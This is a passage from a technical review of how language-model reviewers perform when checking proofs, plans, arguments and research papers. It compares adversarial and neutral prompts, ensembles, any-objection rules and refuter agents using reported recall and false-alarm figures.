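Naik and colleagues ran a second search, this time maximizing balanced accuracy, to find a reviewer that could also accept correct proofs. The resulting reviewer calls the model 12 times. Five calls use the same general grading prompt, and seven use specialized prompts that check, for example, whether each theorem's conditions hold or whether the proof covers every case. The reviewer accepts a proof if at least 8 of the 12 calls accept it.

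One of the seven prompts is still adversarial but uses a different standard. It instructs the model to try hard to find a reason the proof is wrong, but to report only real flaws and forgive small gaps that are trivial to fill. If the model finds nothing, the verdict is "correct". The search thus kept the adversarial effort but reversed Extreme Skeptic's default verdict. Naik and colleagues don't report how well this prompt does alone, so the ensemble's gains can't be attributed to the reversal.

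On one collection, Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy rose from 75.5% to 85.2%, and the share of proofs on which it gave the same verdict in three runs rose from 76.8% to 92.0%. GPT-OSS-120B ended with a miss rate and a false-positive rate of 14% each on the IMO collection. Misses and false positives both fell for the open models, which a lower threshold alone can't achieve. The search had used part of the IMO collection, but the improvement also appeared on the other two collections.

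Variety mattered more than the number of checks. When Naik and colleagues merged the twelve prompts into one long prompt, the two models they tried did about as well as with an ordinary prompt. Running the best single prompt twelve times also fell short of the ensemble. Adding ten more suspicions to an adversarial prompt therefore probably won't help as much as running ten separate reviews.

### When a single objection is enough

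In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) run several reviews of a proof and, instead of taking a vote, reject the proof if any review reports an error. They reason that noticing an error is the hard part, and that a model that reports one usually has a sound explanation.

Suppose one review objects to a given proof with probability p. It stays silent with probability 1 − p, and if the reviews are independent, all n of them stay silent with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one objection is therefore

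1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The same formula applies to a flawed proof, where the objection is a detection, and to a correct proof, where it is a false alarm. The table uses a detection probability of 0.40 and two false-alarm probabilities.

| Reviews | Flawed proof rejected, p = 0.40 | Correct proof rejected, p = 0.03 | Correct proof rejected, p = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 3% | 10% |
| 4 | 87% | 11% | 34% |
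| 8 | 98% | 22% | 57% |
| 12 | 99.8% | 31% | 72% |

The first few reviews offer the best trade-off between recall and false alarms. Going from four reviews to twelve adds 13 points of recall but 19 points of false alarms, even for the reviewer with a false-alarm rate of only 3% per review. Majority voting would catch fewer hard errors, because a majority of eleven reviews would catch this flaw only 25% of the time. Huang and colleagues found that majority voting made almost no difference in practice.

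The 8-of-12 rule lies between these extremes. If each call independently rejected 60% of flawed proofs and 20% of correct ones, requiring five objections would reject 94% of flawed proofs and 7% of correct ones. Acting on any single objection would reject 93% of correct proofs. The formula may also help explain GIMO's false alarms. If a reviewer wrongly objects to 1% of sound steps, a correct proof with 30 steps has a 26% chance of rejection.

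In practice, repeated reviews are far from independent, because a model tends to misjudge the same proofs each time. Huang and colleagues score a reviewer by the harmonic mean of its recall and the share of correct proofs it accepts. GPT-5-mini wrongly rejected 7.7% of correct proofs in a single review, and scored 0.87 when it reviewed each proof twelve times. If its false alarms had been independent, it would have rejected 62% of correct proofs over the twelve reviews and scored at most 0.55. Its actual score implies that it rejected no more than 23%. For the same reason, repeated reviews also find fewer new errors than the formula predicts.

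The preferred version varies what the reviewer reads. The reviewer checks the whole proof, then each half with the full proof as context, then each quarter, stopping after the first round in which it finds an error. With three rounds, a proof gets at most seven checks. The table shows the effect on GPT-5-mini for the IMO collection and a subset of it. The recall figures for a single review follow from the reported scores.

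| Proofs | Single review: recall / false positives | Up to seven checks: recall / false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 66% / 8.3% | 81.6% / 15.0% |
| 300 | 68% / 7.7% | 84.2% / 14.3% |

On the full collection, d′ rises only from about 1.8 to 1.9, while the criterion falls from about 0.5 to 0.1. By the official labels, most of the change is therefore a greater tendency to reject proofs. The method costs about 1.4 cents per proof, compared with 0.6 cents for a single review and 7.1 cents for twelve.

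### What the rejected "correct" proofs contained

Huang and colleagues then read a sample of the rejections that counted as false alarms. They called an objection "critical" if it exposed a serious error or gap that the graders had missed, "minor" if the fault was easy to fix, and "nonsense" if the reviewer had misunderstood the proof or the problem.

| Reviewer | Rejections read | Nonsense | Minor | Critical |
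|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| GPT-5 | 20 | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| GPT-5-mini | 20 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Qwen3-30B | 20 | 18 | 1 | 1 |

All four reviewers worked under the same rule and the same prompts, which told them to accept proofs with only minor faults. Gemini 3 Pro's objections to supposedly correct proofs were usually worth a mathematician's time, but Qwen3-30B's almost never were. Whether to act on a single objection therefore depends heavily on the reviewer. A strong model may have found a fault that its other passes missed, while extra passes give a weak model more chances to misread the proof.

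The labels also make strong reviewers look worse than they are. If the 20 GPT-5-mini cases are typical, half of the model's apparent false alarms on the IMO collection were real detections, and its false-positive rate with repeated checks was nearer 8% than 15%. But the samples are small, and eight out of ten is compatible with a true share from 44% to 97%. The people who classified the objections had also designed the method.

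Qwen3-30B's overall score nevertheless rose from 0.52 to 0.79 with the progressive checks, one of the larger gains. This gain is less reassuring than it looks because nonsensical objections to flawed proofs also count toward the score. Such a reviewer may still be useful to someone who only wants to discard bad proofs, but it isn't useful to an author trying to repair one.

A test on new proofs avoids the problem of faulty labels. Huang and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro write, review and revise solutions to the six problems of the 2025 IMO, then graded the results by hand. The total score rose from 13 out of 42 without review to 17 with twelve repeated reviews and 22 with progressive checks, but six problems are too few to rank the methods. On problem 5, the score fell from 6 to 4 with either kind of review, and in a second set of problems the process sometimes spoiled correct solutions.

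### Similar judgment, different strictness

Kong and colleagues tested newer models on 888 proofs of university-level problems, from undergraduate courses to doctoral qualifying exams. When selecting the proofs, they favored ones that an automatic reviewer was unsure about, so these are harder than average to judge. They also checked whether each model's explanation matched the experts' account of the error. In the table, d′ is calculated from the reported rates.

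| Reviewer | Flawed proofs rejected | Rejected with a matching explanation | Correct proofs rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 73.3% | 55.1% | 21.1% | 1.42 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.6% | 55.8% | 21.9% | 1.32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.0% | 39.1% | 6.0% | 1.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 37.9% | 35.0% | 3.6% | 1.49 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 38.7% | 32.0% | 4.8% | 1.38 |

GPT-5.5 rejected almost twice as many flawed proofs as Claude Opus 4.8, but on these figures it was much stricter, not better at telling flawed proofs from correct ones. The same adversarial instruction could therefore be much more useful for Claude Opus 4.8 than for GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.8 could catch many more flawed proofs by lowering its threshold for rejection, while GPT-5.5 already rejects one correct proof in five. This is a prediction from the rejection rates, since the experiment didn't vary the instructions.

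GPT-5.5's extra rejections were also of lower quality. About a quarter of its rejections of flawed proofs lacked a matching explanation, compared with about one in thirteen for Claude Opus 4.8.

Kong and colleagues classified 94 of GPT-5.5's 95 rejections of correct proofs as over-strict, meaning that the model had treated conventional omissions, equivalent formulations or harmless notation as substantive errors. This seems to conflict with the audit by Huang and colleagues, in which strong models' "false" rejections often identified real errors. The labels may explain the difference, because Kong's experts had analyzed each proof from beginning to end and so probably missed fewer errors. But the classification had no category for errors the experts had missed, apart from "other".

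Together, the two audits suggest that a stronger reviewer raises a different kind of false alarm. Qwen3-30B misunderstood proofs, while GPT-5.5 mostly understood them but applied a stricter standard than the experts did. Clearer wording might correct that strictness.

Kong and colleagues also tested the any-objection rule on a model they had trained with expert annotations. On 94 held-out proofs, increasing the number of reviews from one to eight raised recall from 77.0% to 85.0% and the false-positive rate from 18.6% to 20.6%. If the reviews had been independent, the false-positive rate would have reached 81%, so the model evidently flagged nearly the same correct proofs each time.

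### Checking research proofs step by step

Research proofs rely on outside theorems and on conventions that only specialists know. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* tests an agent designed to verify such proofs on 21 machine-written proofs from FirstProof, a public set of research problems.

The agent divides a proof into steps and writes out the reasoning behind each one in detail. It records which parts of each step come from the proof itself, from outside literature and from routine background. It must support each outside theorem with a proof or a precise source. A step that it can't justify stays "open", and it may call a step "flawed" only if it can state the false claim or invalid inference exactly. It then rechecks that accusation before rejecting the proof. But it also rejects a proof after five attempts without progress, so the final default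 is still "not established".

The table gives averages over three runs. A flawed proof counts as caught only if the reviewer identified an offending step.

| Method | Flawed proofs caught, of 10 | Correct proofs rejected, of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, judging the whole proof | 7.67 | 2.67 |
| Codex with GPT-5.4, told to read strictly | 8 | 3.67 |
| Codex, one sentence at a time | 9 | 2 |
| Step-level agent | 10 | 3 |

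On average, the strict reading caught 0.33 more flawed proofs per run than the plain request and wrongly rejected one more correct proof, although the software around the model also differed. Feeding the model one sentence at a time caught more flawed proofs and rejected fewer correct ones. The full agent caught one more flawed proof than the sentence-by-sentence method but also rejected one more correct proof, so both judged 18 of the 21 proofs correctly. With so few proofs, a difference of one could easily be luck.

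The kinds of error are more informative than the totals. One flawed proof relied on an overly general version of a rule about covering spaces, a construction in topology. All three simpler methods accepted the proof every time. The agent found the problem because it had to state the rule and find support for it.

The same rigor led the agent to object to two correct proofs because they divided by the diagonal entries of a positive semi-definite matrix. The objection followed the textbook definition, which allows those entries to be zero, but specialists in the area take them to be positive.

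One result also favors an adversarial goal. Gemini 3.1 Pro classified all 21 proofs correctly, with no false alarms, when told to "find any flaws or nontrivial gaps" instead of being asked whether the proof was correct. But the problems and expert comments were public, and the model may have learned from them. There is also no reported score for Gemini under the neutral question, so it is unknown how much the wording helped, if at all.

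*Theorist Toolbox* (Koren, 2026) gives a smaller example from economic theory. GPT-5.5 was told to break the results that Claude Opus 4.8 proposed, and it helped catch three false claims. This was one project with one pair of models, and it had no second reviewer with neutral instructions for comparison.

### Late-2026 models and the standard of proof

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tested more recent models on nearly all of the IMO collection, with an ordinary instruction to label each step. Balanced accuracy was 85.4% for Claude Fable 5.1, 83.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 81.8% for Claude Opus 5 and 80.7% for Claude Sonnet 5. GPT-OSS-120B, a much weaker model, had reached about 86% with the twelve-call ensemble. The comparison favors the ensemble, because its designers had tuned it on some of the same proofs. Labeling mistakes may also have lowered the newer models' scores, since Huang and colleagues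 found many overlooked errors in this collection.

One test set contains 200 proofs with labels from Lean. On 26 of them, all four models mislabeled at least one step in the initial run. One of these proofs concerns 1,985 numbers with only small prime factors. Step 5 removes pairs whose product is a perfect square until at most 512 numbers remain, and counts the pairs. The official label for this step is "unjustified", but the counting argument seems sound as written.

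The error appears to be in step 6, which counts the square roots of those products as if each pair had a different one. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol first objected at step 6, and the scoring marked them wrong. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 accepted the whole proof, which is a clearer failure.

Some recent prompts for reviewing research-level proofs combine instructions to be suspicious with an explicit rule about omissions. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026), a test on mathematical conjectures, instructs the reviewer to treat the derivation as untrusted and check every implication. The reviewer may fill in minor routine details if it says so, but must not silently repair a substantive gap. This rule addresses both GPT-5.5's pedantry and the smaller models' tendency to complete the author's argument.

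In *TCS-BENCH*, Paparas, van Wijland and colleagues (2026) measured a reviewer with a similar standard on theorems from theoretical computer science. Their prompt tells the reviewer to tolerate trivial omissions but reject critical gaps. They call Gemini 3.1 Flash, an inexpensive model, four times and accept a proof if at least three calls accept it, so a single objection is not enough to reject it. If each call independently objected to 10% of correct proofs, this rule would reject 5% of them, compared with 34% if any objection were enough. For an error that each call catches 60% of the time, the three-of-four rule would lower recall from 97% to 82%.

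The reviewer agreed with human experts on more than 90% of 100 proofs, half of which were correct. However, it could compare each proof with the published one, which a reviewer of new mathematics could not do, and Paparas and colleagues had automatically optimized its prompt for this task.

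## Reviewing plans, arguments and research papers

A program can test an objection to a function, and mathematicians can usually agree on whether a step in a proof is false. Objections to plans, arguments and papers vary more in how easily they can be checked. A program can simulate some plans action by action, and it can check an argument's structure for circular reasoning. But a business strategy or a research paper always leaves something to object to, because no author can rule out every risk or run every control experiment. A reviewer told to attack such work can keep raising objections indefinitely, and many of them will be true.

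### Plans that a program can simulate

Blocksworld is a standard test problem in automated planning in which a robot hand must rearrange stacks of blocks, one block at a time. Each action has preconditions. For example, the hand can pick up a block only if the hand is empty and nothing sits on the block. A plan is valid if every action's preconditions hold when it is carried out and the blocks end up in the required arrangement. A program called VAL checks both conditions by stepping through the plan, so there is an objective answer to whether a plan is defective.

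In *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) had GPT-4 write plans for 100 Blocksworld problems and then check its own plans. It caught 7 of the 45 invalid plans (16% recall) and wrongly rejected 1 of the 55 valid ones (a 2% false-positive rate).

The set-up exaggerates this leniency. Each time GPT-4 rejected a plan, it had to write another, until it accepted one or had used up 15 rounds. The count covers only the final plans, so it includes almost entirely plans that GPT-4 had just accepted and omits any invalid ones it caught earlier.

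Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by giving 500 plans of known quality to GPT-4. Some were random sequences of actions, which are easy to reject. The researchers also compared three prompts, none of them hostile. The d′ and c values in the table are calculated from the paper's counts.

| Prompt | Invalid plans rejected | Valid plans rejected | d′ | c |
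|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict, then reasons | 81.4% | 15.5% | 1.91 | 0.06 |
| Reasons, then verdict | 78.0% | 8.4% | 2.15 | 0.30 |
| Step-by-step check | 92.5% | 23.9% | 2.15 | −0.36 |

The last two prompts have the same d′ and differ only in criterion. Telling GPT-4 to think step by step made it stricter than asking for reasons first, but no better at telling valid plans from invalid ones. Both prompts have a slightly higher d′ than the first, but the difference could be due to chance.

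GPT-4 rarely rejected a plan for the right reason. A correct critique had to name the first impossible action and its unmet preconditions or, if every action was possible, the goals the plan failed to reach. Of 100 plans with an impossible action, GPT-4 rejected 70 but gave a correct critique of only 8. Across all kinds of invalid plans in this test, it rejected 296 and gave a correct critique of 24.

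GPT-4 could also be extremely strict. When the problems used misleading names for the actions and properties, it rejected 97% of the valid plans and over 99% of the invalid ones. It had not been told to be harsher, but it could no longer follow the plans.

Later models do much better with a more detailed procedure. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) gave the critic each action's preconditions and told it to check the actions in order and work out the state after each one. With Gemini 1.5 Pro as both planner and critic, the share of correct Blocksworld plans rose from 49.8% to 89.3%. With a majority vote over five critiques, the results came close to those with VAL as the checker. They didn't measure the critic's errors, but a critic that often misjudged plans could hardly have come so close. Gemma-2 27B, a smaller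 model, showed no gain on Blocksworld.

A model can also leave the checking to a program. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (2025), GPT-4o and GPT-5 translated plans into a formal language for a model checker, a program that tests whether a system can ever break a stated rule. Some translations gave the result "unknown", and the accuracy figures exclude them, which can make this method look more accurate than a reviewer that must always decide.

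### Agents' plans and design documents

Most plans can't be tested in a simulator. *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents* (2025) tested models as judges of plans for household tasks. OpenAI's o4-mini had a recall of 80% and a precision of 93%, while DeepSeek-R1 had 68% and 100%. DeepSeek-R1 may simply have had a higher threshold for objecting, in which case a stricter instruction could help it more than o4-mini.

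The false-alarm rate can also differ between tasks even when recall is the same. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) tested a verifier on agents' completed runs, not on their plans. The verifier rejected 61% of failed runs in both retail and airline tasks, but it also rejected 17% of successful retail runs (16 of 92) and 41% of successful airline runs (7 of 17). The airline sample is small, but a false-alarm rate measured on one kind of task may not hold for another.

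The value of a rejection also depends on what happens next. In a pilot for *VReAct* (2026), a judge rejected all five plans it reviewed, and the agent then worked without a plan. Working without a plan may have helped, because 12 of the pilot's 15 runs without one succeeded, compared with 1 of the 12 that followed one. The runs used different configurations, so the plans may not have caused the difference.

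Software design documents are closer to the plans that people usually want reviewed. In *Development of Automated Software Design Document Review Methods Using Large Language Models* (2025), Fukuda, Nakagawa and colleagues at Fujitsu divided their review into 11 perspectives and worked out which of them a general-purpose model could take over. They then used GPT models to find inconsistencies between documents.

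In *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review*, Farrag (2026) planted nine defects in each of 47 public design documents. Some were visible in the document, such as contradictory statements. Others contradicted a decision that appeared only in an earlier conversation with the developer. In one case, the developer had asked for chat commands to expire after 60 seconds, but the document said five minutes.

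A change of tone could not make up for missing information. A Claude Opus reviewer that saw only the document found such conflicts in 1 of 423 reviews (141 conflicts, each reviewed three times). When it also saw the conversation, it found them in 416.

Farrag also compared a generic request with one that named the kinds of defect to look for. The Opus reviewer found 88.4% of the visible defects with the specific request and 84.4% with the generic one. For decisions that the document had left out, it found 62.4% with the specific request and 62.9% with the generic one. These differences are small, whereas Park and colleagues got a large gain from naming types of reasoning error. The Opus reviewer may not have needed to be told what to look for.

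With the specific request, the reviewer produced an average of 23 findings per document, about 18 of which matched no planted defect. Farrag did not judge whether those 18 were right, so they can't be counted as false alarms. Combining three reviews raised recall over all kinds of defect from 50.4% to 54.4%, but produced about 69 findings per document, including duplicates.

Long lists can also mislead the judges who score a reviewer. Farrag mixed descriptions of fake defects in with the real ones. For a separate five-stage review system, the judges credited it with finding 11 of 282 fake defects when they saw only its final report, and 24 when they also saw the reports from each stage. An adversarial instruction that produces more objections could raise a reviewer's recall score in the same way, so a fair test needs to include fake defects.

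None of these studies varied the reviewer's stance. No published test seems to have compared neutral and adversarial instructions on the same plans and measured both missed defects and false alarms.

### Five objections to a database migration

Suppose an online shop stores the prices of 200,000 products in dollars, in a database column called `price` that holds exactly two decimal places. The team wants to store whole cents in a new column, `price_cents`, without closing the shop. It writes this plan:

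1. Back up the database, and restore the backup on a test server to confirm that it works.
2. Add an empty column called `price_cents`.
3. Fill it in batches of 5,000 products by multiplying each price by 100.
4. Switch the shop to new software that uses only `price_cents`.
5. Check that no product has an empty `price_cents`.
6. After a week, delete `price`.

A hostile reviewer might raise five objections.

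| Objection | Assessment |
|---|---|
| If staff change a price after step 3 has copied it, the change will be lost at step 4. | Grounded |
| Multiplying by 100 will corrupt some prices, because computers can't store 19.99 exactly. | Spurious |
| Nobody tests the backup. | Spurious |
| The database will store every price twice for a week. | True but immaterial |
| The plan doesn't name anyone to approve each step. | True, and material only for some teams |

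The first objection is about a serious defect. Until step 4, the old software writes only to `price`. If staff raise a price from $20 to $25 after its batch has been copied, the new software will charge $20. Step 5 won't catch this because the new column isn't empty. The team can confirm the problem on its test server and fix it by first installing a version of the software that writes to both columns.

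The objection about 19.99 is wrong because this column stores decimal digits exactly. Many programmers would believe the objection because it would be right for numbers stored in binary floating point. The backup objection overlooks step 1.

The fourth objection is correct but gives the team no reason to change anything, because 200,000 four-byte numbers take up less than a megabyte. A *true but immaterial objection* states a fact about the work that should not change it or the decision about it. Whether an objection is material can depend on facts outside the document. For example, the lack of a named approver may not matter in a plan for two colleagues who share a desk, but it matters at a bank whose rules require one.

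Immaterial objections should be counted separately, because precision depends on whether they count as correct. Suppose a neutral review raises the first and fourth objections and a hostile one raises all five. If every true objection counts as correct, precision is 100% for the neutral review and 60% for the hostile one. If only the defect that the team must fix counts, precision falls to 50% and 20%. The hostile review adds three objections to read but finds no further defect that the team must fix, unless the team needs a named approver.

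This matters most for strong reviewers. When GPT-5.5 wrongly rejected proofs, it had usually applied too strict a standard rather than misunderstood the mathematics. A similar model told to find at least five problems in this plan might avoid false statements but fill its list with trivial problems, which fact-checking wouldn't remove. Asking the reviewer to state the consequence of each problem would help, since "customers pay the old price" is clearly more serious than "the database grows by less than a megabyte".

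A reviewer can raise even more true objections to a strategy. "A competitor may cut its prices" applies to almost any plan to enter a market. The objection becomes useful if the reviewer shows, say, that a competitor's 10% price cut would make the plan lose money.

### Checking the structure of an argument

A program can determine whether an argument has certain defects. Bąba and Chudziak (2026), in *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, worked with 112 short texts whose arguments human annotators had drawn as graphs, with links showing which statements support or undercut others. They planted one defect at a time: a missing field, a duplicate identifier, a link to a statement that didn't exist, or a circle of statements supporting one another.

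Gemini 3.7 Flash detected between 96% and 100% of each kind of defect in at least one of three runs. It also objected to 11 of the 112 correct graphs. Many of these graphs contained an exception (a premise that blocks an argument), which the model sometimes treated as support. Its verdict changed between identical calls on 6.2% of the correct graphs. An adversarial instruction could hardly improve recall here, and four or five extra false alarms in a single run could be ordinary variation between calls.

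A conventional program finds all these defects in about a millisecond, while the model takes nearly three seconds. Bąba and Chudziak therefore recommend using language models only for questions that no exact tool can decide. Most of what people want to know about an argument is of this kind. For example, "Few customers came last Sunday, so few come on any Sunday" generalizes from a single day, but its graph has no defects.

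The model raised 261 objections to the correct graphs, but 218 of them concerned labels for the type of argument, which the researchers had assigned mechanically. Most of those 218 objections were right, so the researchers left them out of the false-alarm count.

Gemini also invented types of argument in 24 of the 112 graphs it generated itself. The specification had never listed the permitted types, so neither the program nor the model could be expected to catch this defect. Telling a reviewer to be harsh wouldn't help, because it would still have no standard to check against.

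### Work that describes its own checks

Authors often describe how carefully they checked their work, and this can affect a reviewer as much as the reviewer's instructions do. In their test of restaurant recommendations, Chen and colleagues varied only the assistant's account of its checks and kept the recommendation and evidence the same. Each flawed recommendation broke one of the user's requirements, and a visible customer review always revealed the problem. The table shows the combined results for the five models.

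| Account of the checks | Sound recommendations rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 2.42 | −0.94 |
| Four-step summary | 50% | 2.25 | −1.12 |
| Each requirement in turn | 60% | 2.66 | −1.59 |
| The same, plus a specific claim of verification | 60% | 2.68 | −1.58 |

The models still found at least 99% of defects when given a confident account, but the longer accounts made them flag sound work as defective more often.

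The evidence that the criterion shifted is stronger than the evidence that sensitivity stayed the same. Each row covers about 285 flawed recommendations. The models missed about four of them in the first row and none in the last, so the last d′ depends heavily on the correction for perfect recall. With recall this high, the test also couldn't have shown much improvement in detection.

The shift varied widely between models. False alarms rose from 58% to 96% for Qwen3-Next-80B, but only from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37% for two Claude Opus models. Qwen's stated confidence was no help in spotting its false alarms, averaging 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it correctly accepted one.

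The models' explanations suggest two causes. In about 60% of the false alarms, the model's stated reason was that a customer review didn't identify the restaurant. When the researchers labeled the reviews with the restaurants' names, this reason disappeared and Qwen's false-alarm rate under the longest account fell from 96% to 65%. In about half of the remaining false alarms, the model treated a requirement that no review confirmed as one that the restaurant failed.

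The models treated the assistant's claims as wrong until convinced otherwise, although the prompt had told them only that the assistant was sometimes wrong and that they should verify its claims. Explicitly telling them to assume the work is wrong would probably reinforce this tendency. A comparison of two framings should therefore use work with the same description of how it was checked, or with no description.

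### Research papers with planted errors

A published paper usually has real weaknesses, so a list of objections alone is weak evidence of a reviewer's skill. Zubeldia and colleagues therefore planted 357 errors in copies of 15 astrophysics and 15 machine-learning papers, and also had each reviewer read the unaltered versions. The errors were in citations, numbers, mathematics and the general text.

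They compared three prompts, none of them hostile. The first was a one-sentence request for a referee report. The second, of 471 words, listed the four kinds of error with short examples. The third, of almost 6,000 words, also explained how to look for the errors. In each cell of the table, the first figure is the share of planted errors found and the second is the share of flags on the unaltered papers that were clearly false.

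| Reviewer and field | One sentence | List of error types | Full procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, astrophysics | 60.5% / 8.7% | 68.9% / 17.1% | 61.3% / 3.4% |
| GPT-5.5, machine learning | 63.9% / 9.2% | 76.1% / 21.4% | 81.1% / 13.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, astrophysics | 36.7% / 1.0% | 52.5% / 19.3% | 53.3% / 5.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, machine learning | 43.9% / 5.9% | 65.9% / 10.9% | 72.2% / 11.5% |
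| Gemini 3.1 Pro, astrophysics | 11.9% / 7.0% | 20.9% / 27.3% | 37.3% / 5.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, machine learning | 11.1% / 3.5% | 48.9% / 21.4% | 51.1% / 22.7% |
| Claude Code, astrophysics | 28.8% / 7.4% | 53.1% / 16.7% | 61.0% / 3.5% |
| Claude Code, machine learning | 34.4% / 7.4% | 66.7% / 12.0% | 73.3% / 6.8% |

The list of error types helped every reviewer find more planted errors, but it also raised the share of false flags. On the astrophysics papers, most of the extra false flags concerned mathematics. The full procedure largely removed this problem on the astrophysics papers, but not for the three plain models on the machine-learning papers.

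Claude Code, which runs Claude Opus 4.7 with tools, improved on both measures in both fields when it was given the full procedure instead of the one-sentence request. The procedure led it to write and run 21 Python scripts to check claims in the astrophysics papers. It wrote none under the short request, although it had the same tools. Skepthical, the researchers' own system, always runs such checks. In astrophysics, it found 70.6% of the planted errors, and only 2.8% of its flags were false. In machine learning, the figures were 76.7% and 4.0%.

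The second figure is a share of flags, so it can get worse while the review gets better. This happened with GPT-5.5 on machine learning. The full procedure cut false flags from 12 to 9 and flags that weren't clearly false from 119 to 60, so the false ones made up a larger share. The removed flags that weren't clearly false were mainly general comments, which are rarely wrong. The reader still saw fewer false flags per paper (0.6 instead of 0.8), and the share of planted errors that the model found rose by 17 percentage points.

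These figures also exclude many of the objections a hostile reviewer might add, because another model discarded any that were tentative or open to interpretation before anyone judged the flags. A prompt that produced dozens of vague complaints could therefore still have a low share of false flags.

True but immaterial objections complicate both measurements. The planted errors labelled "subtle" in the general text were typos and similar slips, while those labelled "clear" included contradictions between a paper's methods and its results. In machine learning, the capable reviewers found 71% of the slips but only 45% of the clear errors, and an overall detection rate counts both kinds equally.

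The model judges struggled to distinguish minor faults from spurious ones in the unaltered papers. Their verdicts on general comments correlated at only 0.32 to 0.58, compared with at least 0.90 when judging whether a review had found a planted error. The researchers checked the detection verdicts for one paper by hand but did not check the false-positive verdicts, so the second figure in each cell is less certain than the first.

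### Reviewers that praised everything

The reviewers in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* were much more lenient. Two older open models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, reviewed 165 conference submissions. Human reviewers had given the clearly rejected papers an average of 3.4 out of 10 and the clearly accepted ones 6.8. When given only the text, the models gave average scores between 7.0 and 7.2 for every group of papers. Half of these reviews described figures the models had never received.

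The two models also missed most of the planted errors, even when told to cross-check claims.

The models' age explains only part of the difference from Zubeldia and colleagues' results. Gemini 3.1 Pro is much newer, yet with a one-sentence request it found only 11% to 12% of the planted errors, about the same as the older models' 12.1%. With the full procedure, it found several times as many. A plain request for a review is therefore a weak baseline for judging an adversarial prompt.

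Asking directly for errors also gives readers more passages to check. Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FLAWS*, planted 713 errors, each undermining a main claim of a published machine-learning paper, and asked five models to rank the passages most likely to contain an error. GPT-5 included the planted error in its first three passages 19.2% of the time and in its first ten 39.1% of the time. A reader who checked ten passages instead of three would therefore read up to 35 more passages for each additional error found. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the number is about 170, because its success rate rose only from 15.7% to 19.8%. The test had no unaltered papers, and some of the other passages may contain real mistakes that the papers' human reviewers missed.

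## Using a second agent to refute the objections

A reviewer that looks hard for defects usually returns a long list, and someone then has to pick out the real ones. A second agent can do part of that work. In the two-stage design, the first reviewer reports anything suspicious, a *refuter* tries to disprove each objection, and the reader sees only the objections that survive. In the `sum_first` example, the refuter could disprove the claim that `range(n)` stops short by running the function once.

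### What a refuter does to the numbers

Suppose reviewers use the neutral and adversarial instructions from the 200-function test on 1,000 functions, 100 of which are defective. At the same recall and false-positive rate, the adversarial reviewer flags 85 defective functions and 333 sound ones. Suppose a refuter then removes 80% of the false flags and, by mistake, 10% of the real ones.

| Setup | Real flags | False flags | Precision |
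|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral reviewer | 70 | 180 | 28% |
| Adversarial reviewer | 85 | 333 | 20% |
| Neutral reviewer and refuter | 63 | 36 | 64% |
| Adversarial reviewer and refuter | 77 | 67 | 53% |

The refuter greatly reduces the number of false flags added by the wide search, while keeping nearly all of the added real ones. Without it, switching from the neutral to the adversarial instruction adds 15 real flags and 153 false ones, or about ten false flags for each real one. With it, the switch adds about 14 real flags and 31 false ones.

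Raising the first reviewer's threshold couldn't achieve this. Under the equal-width model, a threshold high enough to leave only 67 false flags would leave only about 47 real ones. The refuter does better because it adds judgment that the first reviewer lacked.

If a refuter keeps a share k of the real flags and a share m of the false ones, it multiplies the ratio of real to false flags by k/m, which is 0.9/0.2 = 4.5 in the example. If it discards flags at random, k equals m and precision stays the same however many it removes, so a high rejection rate doesn't show that a refuter is good.

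The 80% is also too high if both agents share a misconception. Suppose the refuter holds the same mistaken belief that produced half of the 333 false flags, and so removes none of those and 80% of the rest. About 200 false flags then remain, and precision is 28%, the same as for the neutral reviewer alone.

A refuter also has a default verdict for objections it can neither confirm nor disprove. Discarding them loses real defects that are hard to demonstrate, while keeping them lets vague objections through. *QASecClaw* (2026), which filters warnings from programs that scan code for security flaws, defaults to keeping the whole batch when its filtering model crashes, times out or returns garbled output, so a malfunction can't silently remove a warning about a real flaw.

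### CriticGPT and the length of a critique

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) describes a tradeoff between catching real bugs and reporting invented ones. The researchers trained CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4, to comment on short pieces of Python code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into the code, then rated critiques without knowing who or what had written them. They recorded whether each critique caught the bug and whether it contained a nitpick or a fake problem.

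Critiques that made more claims were more likely to catch the bug and also more likely to include a false or trivial complaint. Models that more often reported nonexistent bugs also caught more real ones. In one example, a function was supposed to open files only inside `/safedir`. CriticGPT correctly flagged that checking whether a path starts with that name is insecure, because a similarly named directory would pass. It also flagged that the function opened files only for reading, although the task did not require anything else.

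Their search procedure, Force Sampling Beam Search, let them choose how long a critique should be. It forced the model to start a comment by quoting a passage of the code, sampled four continuations, and kept the two that scored highest with a reward model, which predicts how contractors would rate a critique. It then forced another comment from each of the two. After four rounds it had 28 critiques, and it picked the one with the highest value of

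reward score + length modifier × number of quoted passages

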